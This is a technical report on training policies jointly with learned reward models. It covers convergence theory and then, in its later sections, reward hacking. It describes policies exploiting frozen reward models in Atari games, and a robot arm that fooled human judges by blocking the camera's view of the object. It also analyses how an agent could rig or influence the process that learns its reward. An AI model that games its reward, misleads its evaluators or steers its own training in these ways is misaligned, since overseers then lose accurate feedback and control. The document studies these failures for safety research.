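Several theorems show that the policy and the reward model converge in simplified versions of joint training. Most require the reward to change slowly and the policy to stay somewhat random, and none covers the deep networks that engineers train in practice. Limiting how far the policy moves doesn't determine whether the two converge. A policy can also track a wrong reward model perfectly, and the reward model can still be wrong when both stop changing.

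### Learners that oppose each other

The clearest examples of instability come from adversarial training. In Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the classifier that supplies the reward learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's, while the policy learns to produce behaviour that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. Improving either network therefore makes the other's task harder.

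A game with two numbers shows why such training may never settle. One player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The solution is $x = y = 0$, where neither player gains by moving. Suppose both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same moment:

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x$$

Squaring and adding these, the cross terms cancel and leave

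$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, and the players spiral outward. At $\eta = 0.1$ the distance doubles about every 139 steps. A trust region makes the steps smaller, which slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. If the players take turns, so that $y$ is updated using the new $x$, they circle the solution without getting closer on average.

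A penalty on large values changes the outcome. With a penalty of strength $b$ on both players, each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{(1-\eta b)^2 + \eta^2}$. This is 0.995 when $\eta$ and $b$ are both 0.1, so the players now spiral inward. Convergence is also possible if only $x$ has the penalty but responds fully to each new $y$. The best response is $x = -y/b$, so

$$y' = \left(1 - \frac{\eta}{b}\right) y$$

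and $y$ shrinks towards zero whenever $\eta$ is less than $2b$. If $x$ is the policy and $y$ the reward, the entropy bonus acts as the penalty. The policy adapts quickly and the reward moves slowly. Convergence proofs for learned rewards rely on the same combination.

Large experiments give some idea of what helps in deep networks. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents, varying over 50 design choices. They found that ordinary regularisers for the classifier, such as dropout and weight decay, often did about as well as ones designed for adversarial training. Christiano and colleagues used both dropout and weight decay in their Atari reward models.

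### Preference labels come from a fixed standard

People who compare clips are not trying to lower the policy's reward. They prefer the same behaviour whatever the policy is currently doing. In the two-number picture, let $y$ be the reward model's estimate of some quantity and $y^*$ its true value. Refitting then looks more like

$$y' = y + \eta\, w(x)\,(y^* - y)$$

where $w(x)$ is how often the policy produces comparisons that reveal the error. The policy affects the speed of the correction but not its direction, so with small steps $y$ can't spiral away.

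However, training can stop too early. If the reward model undervalues an action and the policy no longer takes it, $w(x)$ falls to zero and no later comparison includes that action. The two models then converge with the error uncorrected. In preference learning, this failure seems more likely than endless cycling.

Cycling is still possible in a real network, because the reward model may not be able to represent the true reward. Its best fit then depends on the policy's current behaviour, and correcting one error can bring back another. A model that can represent the true reward avoids this, because that reward is the best fit to any large set of comparisons, whichever policy produced them. Discarding old labels could also cause cycling. Training for the 2017 Atari reward models kept only the latest 3,000 labels, so a policy could in principle return to an old mistake once the labels that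 corrected it had been discarded.

### Rewards that change arbitrarily

Regret theory makes no assumption about why the reward changes. Let $V_k(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in episode $k$, under the reward function for that episode, and let $\pi_k$ be the policy in use. Static regret is the shortfall against the best fixed policy, and dynamic regret is the shortfall against the best policy for each episode:

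$$\text{static} = \max_\pi \sum_k V_k(\pi) - \sum_k V_k(\pi_k), \qquad \text{dynamic} = \sum_k \Big[\max_\pi V_k(\pi) - V_k(\pi_k)\Big]$$

In the news-summary example, suppose the old reward model scores three episodes and the model with new judgements scores a fourth. Over the four episodes, the fluent summary with an invented fact has the highest total, 5.0 against 4.5 for the short accurate one. A policy that invents facts in every episode therefore has no static regret, but its dynamic regret includes 2.5 points for the fourth episode, where the short accurate summary scores higher.

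Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour's *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (2005) gave an early bound on static regret when an opponent chooses the rewards and the environment's dynamics are fixed and known. Its algorithm runs a separate learner in every state. Static regret grows only as the square root of the number of steps, so the average regret per step tends to zero. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of actions and on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades, but not on the number of states.

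Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments*, bounded dynamic regret for an update that resembles TRPO:

$$\pi_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{k-1}(a \mid s)\, e^{\alpha Q_{k-1}(s,a)}$$

This policy maximises an estimate of the return minus $1/\alpha$ times the KL divergence from the previous policy. The algorithm also restarts from a uniform policy at regular intervals, which stops old rewards from accumulating in the exponent.

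Their bound depends on $P$, the total distance that the best policy moves over the run. With $T$ for the total number of steps, and leaving out logarithms and the size of the problem, it has three regimes:

| Movement of the best policy | Growth of dynamic regret |
|---|---|
| Almost none | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Moderate | $T^{2/3}P^{1/3}$ |
| Large in nearly every episode | $T$, which is no guarantee |

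In the middle regime, the bound on the average shortfall per step is proportional to $(P/T)^{1/3}$. This bound goes to zero only if the refits move the best policy less and less over time. If they keep moving it at a constant rate, the bound stays above zero, and halving it requires the best policy to move eight times more slowly.

The recommended settings also depend on how fast the reward changes. When the best policy moves eight times as fast, the interval between restarts should be a quarter as long and $\alpha$ should be twice as large, which weakens the pull towards the previous policy.

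The theorem suits a learned reward model well. It assumes full information: after each episode, the algorithm receives the reward for every state and action, including actions the policy didn't take. Few real environments provide this, but a reward model can score any behaviour. The theorem also allows the reward to depend on the policy's past behaviour, as a refitted reward model does. Preference learning is easier in one respect, since the policy can train on a new reward model before acting again. Fei and colleagues also analysed a version that uses the latest reward to predict the next one, and its bound is smaller when the estimated action values change little between episodes.

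But the guarantee is too weak for real networks. It applies only to a finite table of states, and the algorithm needs an upper limit on $P$ in advance. Learning an unknown environment adds a term of about $\sqrt{H^3S^2AT}$ to the bound, for $T$ total steps in episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 100-step episodes, this term stays above the trivial limit of $T$ until about 4 trillion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas the 2017 Atari runs lasted 50 million. Restarting a language model from a uniform policy would also erase everything it had learned.

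Low regret says nothing about the true reward either. A reward model that gives every behaviour the same score produces no regret at all.

### A fast policy and a slow reward

Inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward to demonstrations instead of comparisons. In the version that Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, analysed, the goal is a reward $r_\varphi$ whose best policy makes the expert's actions as likely as possible. That best policy, $\pi_\varphi$, maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. The gradient of the log-likelihood $L$ is

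$$\nabla L(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\varphi r_\varphi(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\varphi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\varphi r_\varphi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

It raises the reward for what the expert does and lowers it for what the policy does, much as a GAIL classifier would.

Computing this gradient exactly would mean training the policy to completion after every change in the reward. Zeng and colleagues alternate one policy update with one reward update instead. Their proof tracks the error $e_k$ in the policy's action values, compared with those of the best policy for the current reward:

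$$e_k \le \gamma\, e_{k-1} + c\,\lVert \varphi_k - \varphi_{k-1} \rVert$$

Each policy update multiplies the old error by $\gamma$, and each reward update adds an error proportional to its size. If each reward update adds $d$, the error settles at no more than $d/(1-\gamma)$, or $100d$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The policy's lag behind the reward is therefore bounded, and smaller reward updates reduce it proportionally.

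Very small reward steps would make the reward take too long to learn. For a run of $K$ iterations with reward steps proportional to $K^{-\sigma}$, the bound on the average squared gradient contains the terms $K^{-\sigma}$ and $K^{-(1-\sigma)}$. The best compromise is $\sigma = 1/2$, which makes both the policy's error and the average squared gradient fall at least as fast as $K^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the number of iterations halves the bound.

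The two speeds refer to how far each model moves, since both get the same number of updates. By the same inequality, the reward model can also stay frozen and then jump, if the policy has time to catch up. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy needs about 460 updates to shrink the error caused by a jump to 1% of its initial size. But these are exact updates of the whole policy, and a real network would need many gradient steps for each. The declining labelling rate in the 2017 experiments follows the same logic.

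Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, treat inverse reinforcement learning as a zero-sum game between the policy and the reward. The game converges because the policy has an entropy bonus and the reward changes slowly. With a reward learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ iterations, the policy's average shortfall under the current reward falls at the same rate. The method needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to find a reward under which the expert is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, if the chosen class contains such a reward, and about $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples to bring the resulting policy within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's.

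Unlike Zeng's proof, which assumes exact action values, this one works with estimates from finite samples. But it requires a reward that is linear in known features, a finite set of states, and a simulator that can start from any state and action.

Zeng's theorem allows nonlinear rewards but requires their gradients to change smoothly. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, break this condition. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to two-layer ReLU networks, but the guaranteed convergence is much slower. With one critic update per reward update, the bound falls as $K^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many iterations. If the number of critic updates grows during the run, the rate improves to $K^{-1/4}$, and halving the bound takes 16 times as many iterations.

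Part of the error shrinks only as the networks get wider, however long they train. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method finds the globally best reward in the limit of infinite width. The proof approximates each network by a linear model around its starting weights, so it doesn't apply to networks that learn new features as they train. Their experiments used networks with only 64 units per layer.

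The practical results are good. Zeng and colleagues compared their method with GAIL on simulated robots, using one expert demonstration, six random seeds and SAC as the policy optimiser for both. The table gives each average score as a share of the expert's.

| Task | GAIL | Slow reward, fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 78% | 87% |
| HalfCheetah | 65% | 80% |
| Walker | 21% | 84% |
| Ant | 19% | 84% |
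| Humanoid | 56% | 98% |

In the later experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the spread between runs on Ant was 532 points for GAIL and 12 for their method. However, the methods differ in their objectives as well as their speeds, and GAIL originally used TRPO instead of SAC. A clean test would vary only the reward's learning rate.

The policy and the reward model can also converge on an incomplete reward. Zeng and colleagues learned a reward from a four-legged robot and used it to train a policy for a disabled version of the same robot. That policy scored 188, higher than policies trained with the rival methods, but a policy trained on the true reward scored 320.

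### How a reward model changes its own data

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, treat the reward model's influence on its own data as a nested, or bilevel, problem. The inner problem is to find the best policy for a given reward, and the outer problem is to find the reward that best predicts people's choices between that policy's clips. Let $z$ be a labelled pair of clips, $U_\varphi(z)$ the log-likelihood that the reward model gives to the label, and $p_\varphi(z)$ the probability of the pair under the policy trained on $r_\varphi$. The outer objective and its gradient are

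$$G(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\varphi}\big[U_\varphi(z)\big]$$

$$\nabla G(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\varphi U_\varphi(z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[U_\varphi(z)\,\nabla_\varphi \log p_\varphi(z)\big]$$

Ordinary refitting uses only the first term. It improves predictions on the current clips but doesn't account for how a change in the reward will change the next ones. Without the second term, the loop can still converge to a reward model that fits the clips from the policy trained on it. Refitting with the full gradient instead optimises for the reward model's accuracy after the policy has responded to it.

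The second term is expensive because it requires the derivative of the best policy's parameters $\theta^*$ with respect to the reward's:

$$\nabla_\varphi \theta^* = -\,\nabla^2_{\varphi\theta} V \,\big(\nabla^2_\theta V\big)^{-1}$$

Here $V$ is the policy's expected return under $r_\varphi$. The Hessian, which must be inverted, has one entry for every pair of policy parameters. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) calculate that the Hessian for a policy network with 2.6 million parameters would have about 7 trillion entries.

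Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the outer objective falls as $1/T$ over $T$ reward updates. The proof assumes exact derivatives, a unique best policy parameter and a Hessian with no eigenvalues near zero. ReLU networks violate the last two conditions. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves the policy unchanged, so the best parameters are not unique and the Hessian has zero eigenvalues.

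The experiments used a simulated teacher on one walking and two manipulation tasks, with five seeds each. The method improved sample efficiency by up to 63% over existing methods, including PEBBLE. After 500,000 steps, its policy could open a door, while PEBBLE's got stuck. Better results on three tasks are encouraging, but they don't show that the loop fails to converge without the extra term.

Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, avoid the Hessian. With an entropy bonus of strength $b$, the best policy is proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/b}$, so its derivative has a simple form:

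$$\nabla_\varphi \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{b}\Big(\nabla_\varphi Q^*(s,a) - \nabla_\varphi V^*(s)\Big)$$

$$\nabla_\varphi Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\varphi r_\varphi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The expression in large brackets has the same form as an advantage, with the gradient of the reward model in place of the reward, so engineers can estimate it by running the policy. The convergence proof covers finite sets of states and actions, but the experiments used deep networks on Atari games and simulated robots. The table compares the paper's method, SoBiRL, with Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method and with SAC trained on the true reward. The two preference methods used 3,000 pairs of clips, and all scores are averages over five seeds.

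| Task | 2017 method | SoBiRL | SAC, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,125 | 8,460 | 9,780 |
| Seaquest | 562 | 747 | 891 |
| Space Invaders | 484 | 596 | 784 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,467 | 4,284 | 5,770 |
| Walker2d | 2,389 | 2,996 | 4,553 |
| Hopper | 2,456 | 2,812 | 2,208 |

SoBiRL scored 15–38% higher than the 2017 method on every task. Yang and colleagues describe its performance as on a par with SAC's, but SAC was clearly ahead on five of the six tasks.

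SoBiRL's reward model predicted preferences on BeamRider with only about 54% accuracy, compared with 85% for the 2017 method. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the gradient having two terms, one that fits the preferences and one that searches for rewards that lead to better policies. But both terms belong to the gradient of a single objective, predicting preferences well, so accuracy near chance is hard to reconcile with success on that objective. SoBiRL's policy may have produced clips so similar in quality that the comparisons were harder to predict. Whatever the cause, a reward model this inaccurate would be a poor guide for training a new policy.

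The nested objective is questionable. Suppose the reward model is perfect and the policy always gives equally good answers. Every comparison is then a coin flip, with a log-likelihood of −0.69. If half of the answers were terrible instead, half of the random pairs would be easy to predict, and the average would rise to about −0.35. The second term of the gradient can therefore favour a reward that leads the policy to keep behaving badly some of the time, because this makes people's choices more predictable.

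Saxena and colleagues extended the Hessian-free approach to continuous states and actions, and to policy networks that can't represent the ideal policy exactly. Their method needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to bring the average squared gradient down to $\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^3$ for the best earlier method. Errors from the limited policy and critic networks remain however long training lasts.

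With 500 comparisons, their method earned more reward than the earlier one on two simulated tasks, walking and running. They did not include ordinary preference learning as a baseline, so the experiment can't show whether the second term was worth estimating. They set the entropy coefficient to 100, which multiplies that term by 0.01. The term sums gradients over many steps, so it may still have had a noticeable effect, and running the method without it would have helped show whether it did.

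### Better data from a better policy

The policy's influence on its own data can also speed up convergence. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO, in which the log-ratio of the policy to a reference policy serves as the reward. In each round, on-policy DPO samples pairs of answers from the current policy, collects labels and updates the policy on them.

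The analysis depends on coverage, a measure of how much the current policy's answers reveal about the target policy. Let $r_k$ be the distance to the target after round $k$, $n$ the number of comparisons per round, and $C(r)$ the worst coverage at distance $r$, where a larger number means poorer coverage. With high probability the distance obeys

$$r_{k+1}^2 \lesssim \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

As the policy approaches the target, $C$ falls and each new batch becomes more informative. At distance $r$ from the target, $C(r)$ can be as large as $e^{2r}$. Suppose it is that large, the policy starts at a distance of 5, and the first batch is just large enough to halve the distance. Three more batches of the same size, each collected from the updated policy, then reduce it to 0.21, 0.021 and 0.017. Collecting all four batches from the starting policy would reduce it only to 1.25.

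Kim and colleagues prove that the distance falls exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. They also prove that any method limited to the starting policy's samples is much slower in the worst case. In their experiments, on-policy training outperforms off-policy training and improves steadily from round to round, consistent with the theory.

However, the first batch must be large enough to start the process, and the required size can grow exponentially with the initial distance. The theorem also assumes that the log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation, and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If an AI judge supplies the labels, the policy converges to the judge's preferences, including its mistakes.

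The reference policy must also stay fixed. If it were updated each round, the reward would accumulate until the policy collapsed onto the single highest-scoring answer.

Coverage here concerns only the target policy's answers. McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah results suggest that a separate reward model fitted mostly to good answers could still mislead a new policy that starts from scratch.

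## Does updating the reward model prevent reward hacking?

On Atari games, updating the reward model during training did not prevent reward hacking, but it kept the hacking from lasting. New judgements lower the scores of behaviour that the policy has begun to exploit. But they arrive only once that behaviour is common enough to appear in the comparisons, and they help only if the judges can see what is wrong with it. Updating also gives the policy some influence over its own future reward, which it would not have with a frozen reward model.

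### Real improvement and growing error

Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the reward model's score, and $e = \hat r - r^*$ the reward model's error. Subtracting the error from the score at every step gives

$$J^*(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t e(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The true return equals the predicted return minus the reward model's average error on what the policy visits. A policy can therefore raise its predicted return either by behaving better or by moving towards behaviour that the reward model overrates, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish between the two.

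For a single decision, it is possible to work out how much of each the policy gets. Take the best policy under a KL penalty, which is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{\hat r/b}$. As the penalty weakens and $1/b$ rises, the two averages change at the rates

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r^*]}{d(1/b)} = \mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Cov}(e, r^*), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[e]}{d(1/b)} = \mathrm{Var}(e) + \mathrm{Cov}(e, r^*)$$

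where the variances and the covariance are over the policy's current behaviour. If the errors have nothing to do with the true reward, the covariance is zero and both averages rise, so the policy improves while the reward model overrates it more and more. The true reward falls only when the overrated behaviour is bad enough, and common enough, for a negative covariance to outweigh the variance of the true reward.

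These formulas are a case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait spreads according to its covariance with fitness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small policy trained with GRPO. A trait correlated with the reward became more common even though the reward never depended on it, and the equation closely matched its rise. A trait that no available action displayed could not spread. Optimisation selects for a reward model's error more directly than for the correlated trait, because the error is part of the score.

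The news-summary example shows the whole process. The old reward model supplies the scores and the column for new judgements supplies the true reward:

| $1/b$ | Share with an invented fact | Predicted reward | Average error | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.77 | −0.37 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.85 | −0.31 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.98 | −0.11 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.18 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 49% | 1.46 | 1.23 | 0.23 |
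| 5 | 73% | 1.72 | 2.07 | −0.35 |

At first the policy gains by replacing long accurate summaries with short ones, which people do prefer. Then the invented facts take over. (The error starts out negative, but only its changes matter, because comparisons leave the zero point of the scores open.)

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then trained a language model policy against a frozen smaller model. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell.

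Refitting the reward model reduces the error in the predicted return. It doesn't immediately change the true return, because the policy is still the same, but later updates move the policy away from behaviour that no longer scores highly.

How soon new comparisons include an exploit depends on how many each refit adds. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, each refit added about 50 pairs of clips early in a run and about 5 near the end. If an exploit appears in 1% of clips, the chance that at least one new clip shows it is 63% with 50 pairs but only 10% with 5. If it appears in 20% of clips, the chance is 89% even with 5 pairs. Reducing the labelling rate over a run helps the reward settle down, but it also means that an exploit the policy discovers late can spread a long way before it appears in a labelled clip.

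### Nine Atari games with a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues directly tested whether continued labelling matters. They used the six games from the earlier comparison with A3C and added three that are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Policies made no progress from preferences alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so the main method also used recordings of an expert player.

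For each game, the team first trained a policy and a reward model together on the full schedule of 6,800 labels. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new policy from scratch for 50 million steps. One would expect the new policy to learn more easily, because its reward model was fully trained from the first step, whereas the original policy had started with one fitted to a few hundred labels.

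The new policies did not do significantly better than the jointly trained ones in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed, because the policies had found loopholes in the frozen reward model.

The number of labels can't explain the difference, since both reward models ended up with 6,800 labels. The models differed in whose behaviour their labels described. The frozen model's labels came from the path that the first policy took through the game, and the second policy could take a different one. In joint training, people or programs can label an exploit as soon as it makes up a noticeable part of the current policy's play.

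The reason these three games had the worst loopholes is less certain. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, most of the action earns no points, so many pairs of clips are ties and give the reward model little information. The team also found that reward models were less accurate over 25 steps than over 1,000, and they think that policies can exploit badly timed rewards. For example, if a reward model gives some of the credit for picking up a key while the player is still walking towards it, a policy could walk back and forth in front of the key forever.

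Reward hacking also occurred during joint training. The game score sometimes dropped as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but it then recovered. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent hacking only when the feedback was frozen, and concluded that online feedback is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari.

"Preventing" is a bit strong given those temporary drops. A temporary drop does no harm in a video game, but a robot or a deployed assistant could do real damage before the correction arrived. The delay is also longer with human labels. Synthetic labels arrived every 100,000 steps, while human contractors labelled clips about every six hours, in which time the policy took another 1.2 million steps.

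A policy can still be poor even when there is no lasting hacking. In Hero, joint training with synthetic labels scored 35,000, compared with 106,000 for the same algorithm trained on the true reward. In Private Eye, adding preferences made the policy worse than imitation alone, unless the expert's recordings also supplied some of the labels. The experiment is still strong evidence for the main point, because the same reward model that had worked well for one policy failed badly for the next.

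### Errors that new labels leave in place

Refitting fits the reward model to the judges. If $r_h$ is the reward that their judgements imply, the error splits into two parts:

$$e = (\hat r - r_h) + (r_h - r^*)$$

Collecting more labels on the policy's new outputs makes the reward model better at predicting human judgments, but it doesn't correct errors in the judgments themselves. For example, a robot that OpenAI trained to grasp objects learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People preferred those clips, so the error was entirely in their judgments.

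The human labels in the Atari experiments produced several errors of this kind. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this preference accurately, so the policy could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors rated clips lower when the player died, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the policy became passive. They also favoured clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", places where the policy repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

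Random mistakes mattered less. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes also tend to average out as labels accumulate, whereas more labels reinforce a preference for hitting the ball.

Even with a perfect judge, the reward model can contain errors, because a comparison records only which clip is better. The label is the same whether a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100. To learn the difference between 11 and 100, the reward model needs comparisons with clips worth something in between. In Seaquest, the labels didn't show how much more bringing divers to the surface was worth than shooting enemies.

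Dropping old labels can let a corrected error return, because once the policy stops using an exploit, the old labels are the only evidence against it. Ibarz and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping every label. The 2017 Atari runs discarded their first 2,500 labels, so only corrections among those were at risk of being undone. Forgetting is a plausible danger, but it is unknown whether any policy has returned to an exploit because of it. A simple precaution would be to keep the comparisons that exposed past exploits and discard only the routine ones as they age.

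### When the agent can steer what it learns

A policy can only exploit existing errors in a frozen reward model, but when updates continue during training, its behaviour also affects how the reward model changes. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses what an agent would do if it understood this and planned for it.

Their agent acts for a fixed number of steps, producing a history $h$ of actions and observations. A learning process then assigns probabilities $P(R \mid h)$ to possible reward functions $R$. The agent wants to score well on whatever it ends up learning, so it chooses the policy that maximises

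$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

The policy appears twice in effect, because the history determines both how well the agent does and which reward function does the scoring.

In their running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the first answer as final. Banking is worth 10 and medicine is worth 1, because banking is the easier goal. If the child already knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", it chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, asking her still yields 9, against 1 for asking the father. The child therefore accepts the penalty, even though it is a pure loss under both reward functions.

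Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that limit such behaviour. A learning process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the history, the average of the reward functions that the agent will learn is the same whatever the agent does. It is *uninfluenceable* if there is a fact about the environment $\mu$ that settles the reward function, and the history only provides evidence about that fact:

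$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. The agent gains nothing by manipulating it, although it may still gain by learning more.

Unriggability alone does not prevent reward hacking. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function rewards winning with that colour. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the reward functions but not the colours. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

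Armstrong and colleagues put the career example into a small grid world and trained agents with Q-learning. The money and the stethoscope lay near the starting square, the father was one step away, and the mother was two steps away. The researchers compared the ordinary agent with one whose reward function was defined as whatever the mother would say if asked. They also used that definition as the true reward.

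| What the parents would say | Learning process | Ordinary agent, by its own measure | Ordinary agent, true reward | Alternative agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable, influenceable | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Uninfluenceable | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

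The second row is the most worrying. An agent that hasn't asked anyone weights the two careers equally, so it values pursuing money without asking at about 5. Asking would replace this with the doctor's reward of 1, so the agent never asks, even though it has learned what the answer would be.

The alternative agent is an example of a general remedy, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the reward as what the process would have learned under some fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling the agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so. The remedy is difficult to apply because somebody has to work out what would have happened and define terms such as "asking" precisely in advance.

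They also conclude that a process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Ordinary refitting on human comparisons is such a process. In the 2017 Pong experiment, for example, the reward model's score for winning a point depended on whether the policy had produced any clips of won points.

### Does training reinforce influence?

There is a good reply to this argument. Armstrong's agent plans over what it will later learn, but the methods in this report don't calculate that. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the parameters of the reward model that results from refitting on the behaviour of policy $\pi_\theta$. For a single decision, an agent that took its influence into account would follow the gradient

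$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r_{\phi(\theta)}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_\phi\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \hat r_{\phi(\theta)}\big]$$

The second term is the incentive to make the next reward model more generous. A2C, TRPO, PPO and GRPO compute only the first term, because they treat the current scores as constants. The incentive doesn't enter through the returns either, because rewards given after the next refit usually have little or no weight in them. In the Atari work, refits were 100,000 steps apart, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004% of its value. In language-model training, the return for an answer normally ends with the answer.

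This reply rules out deliberate investment in a better reward model, but not all influence on it. Behaviour that misleads judges about itself, like the hand in front of the camera, gets a high score after each refit. Each policy update then makes that behaviour more common, using only the first term, so the policy needs no foresight. A blog post about predicting AI motivations by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, states the general principle that training selects a pattern to the extent that the behaviour it leads to causes the pattern to be selected.

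Repeated refitting presumably removes the exploits that judges can recognise and leaves the ones they can't, so the hacking that survives many refits should be harder to detect than hacking against a frozen model. The Atari results can't show whether this happens, because the synthetic judge in those experiments saw the true score of every clip.

Influence that pays off only later, or for other behaviour, needs a different route. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found one in a game where an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

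| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by ½ but lowers the next round's by 1. With a discount factor of zero, the agent should ignore the next round and defect, and plain policy-gradient agents almost always did.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate received higher rewards, so the procedure copied them, and large populations often ended up cooperating. Each learner's objective stayed the same, but selection between learners brought out an incentive that had not influenced their individual updates.

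Q-learning sometimes failed the same test without any population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so most of its experience of cooperating followed earlier cooperation, and it wrongly credited the current move with the reward for the previous one. The policy-gradient defence may therefore not apply to DQN, the kind of algorithm that Ibarz and colleagues used.

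Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed its readers' interests. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also made readers' interests shift faster and further. The extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy, so testing a less accurate recommender could miss it.

None of these experiments included a learned reward model, but they are closely analogous to training several policies, each with its own reward model, and keeping the run with the highest predicted reward. This is a crude version of population-based training, and it favours runs whose reward models have come to give inflated scores. Comparing all runs by the same standard, independent of their reward models, would avoid this.

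As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that each one left the benefits of its actions to another. This brought cooperation close to the normal level in the game but did not work well in the recommender. The equivalent for reward models would be to train each policy on a reward model refitted to another policy's behaviour. That would weaken self-serving influence, but it would also give up labels that describe the current policy, which protected the jointly trained Atari policies.

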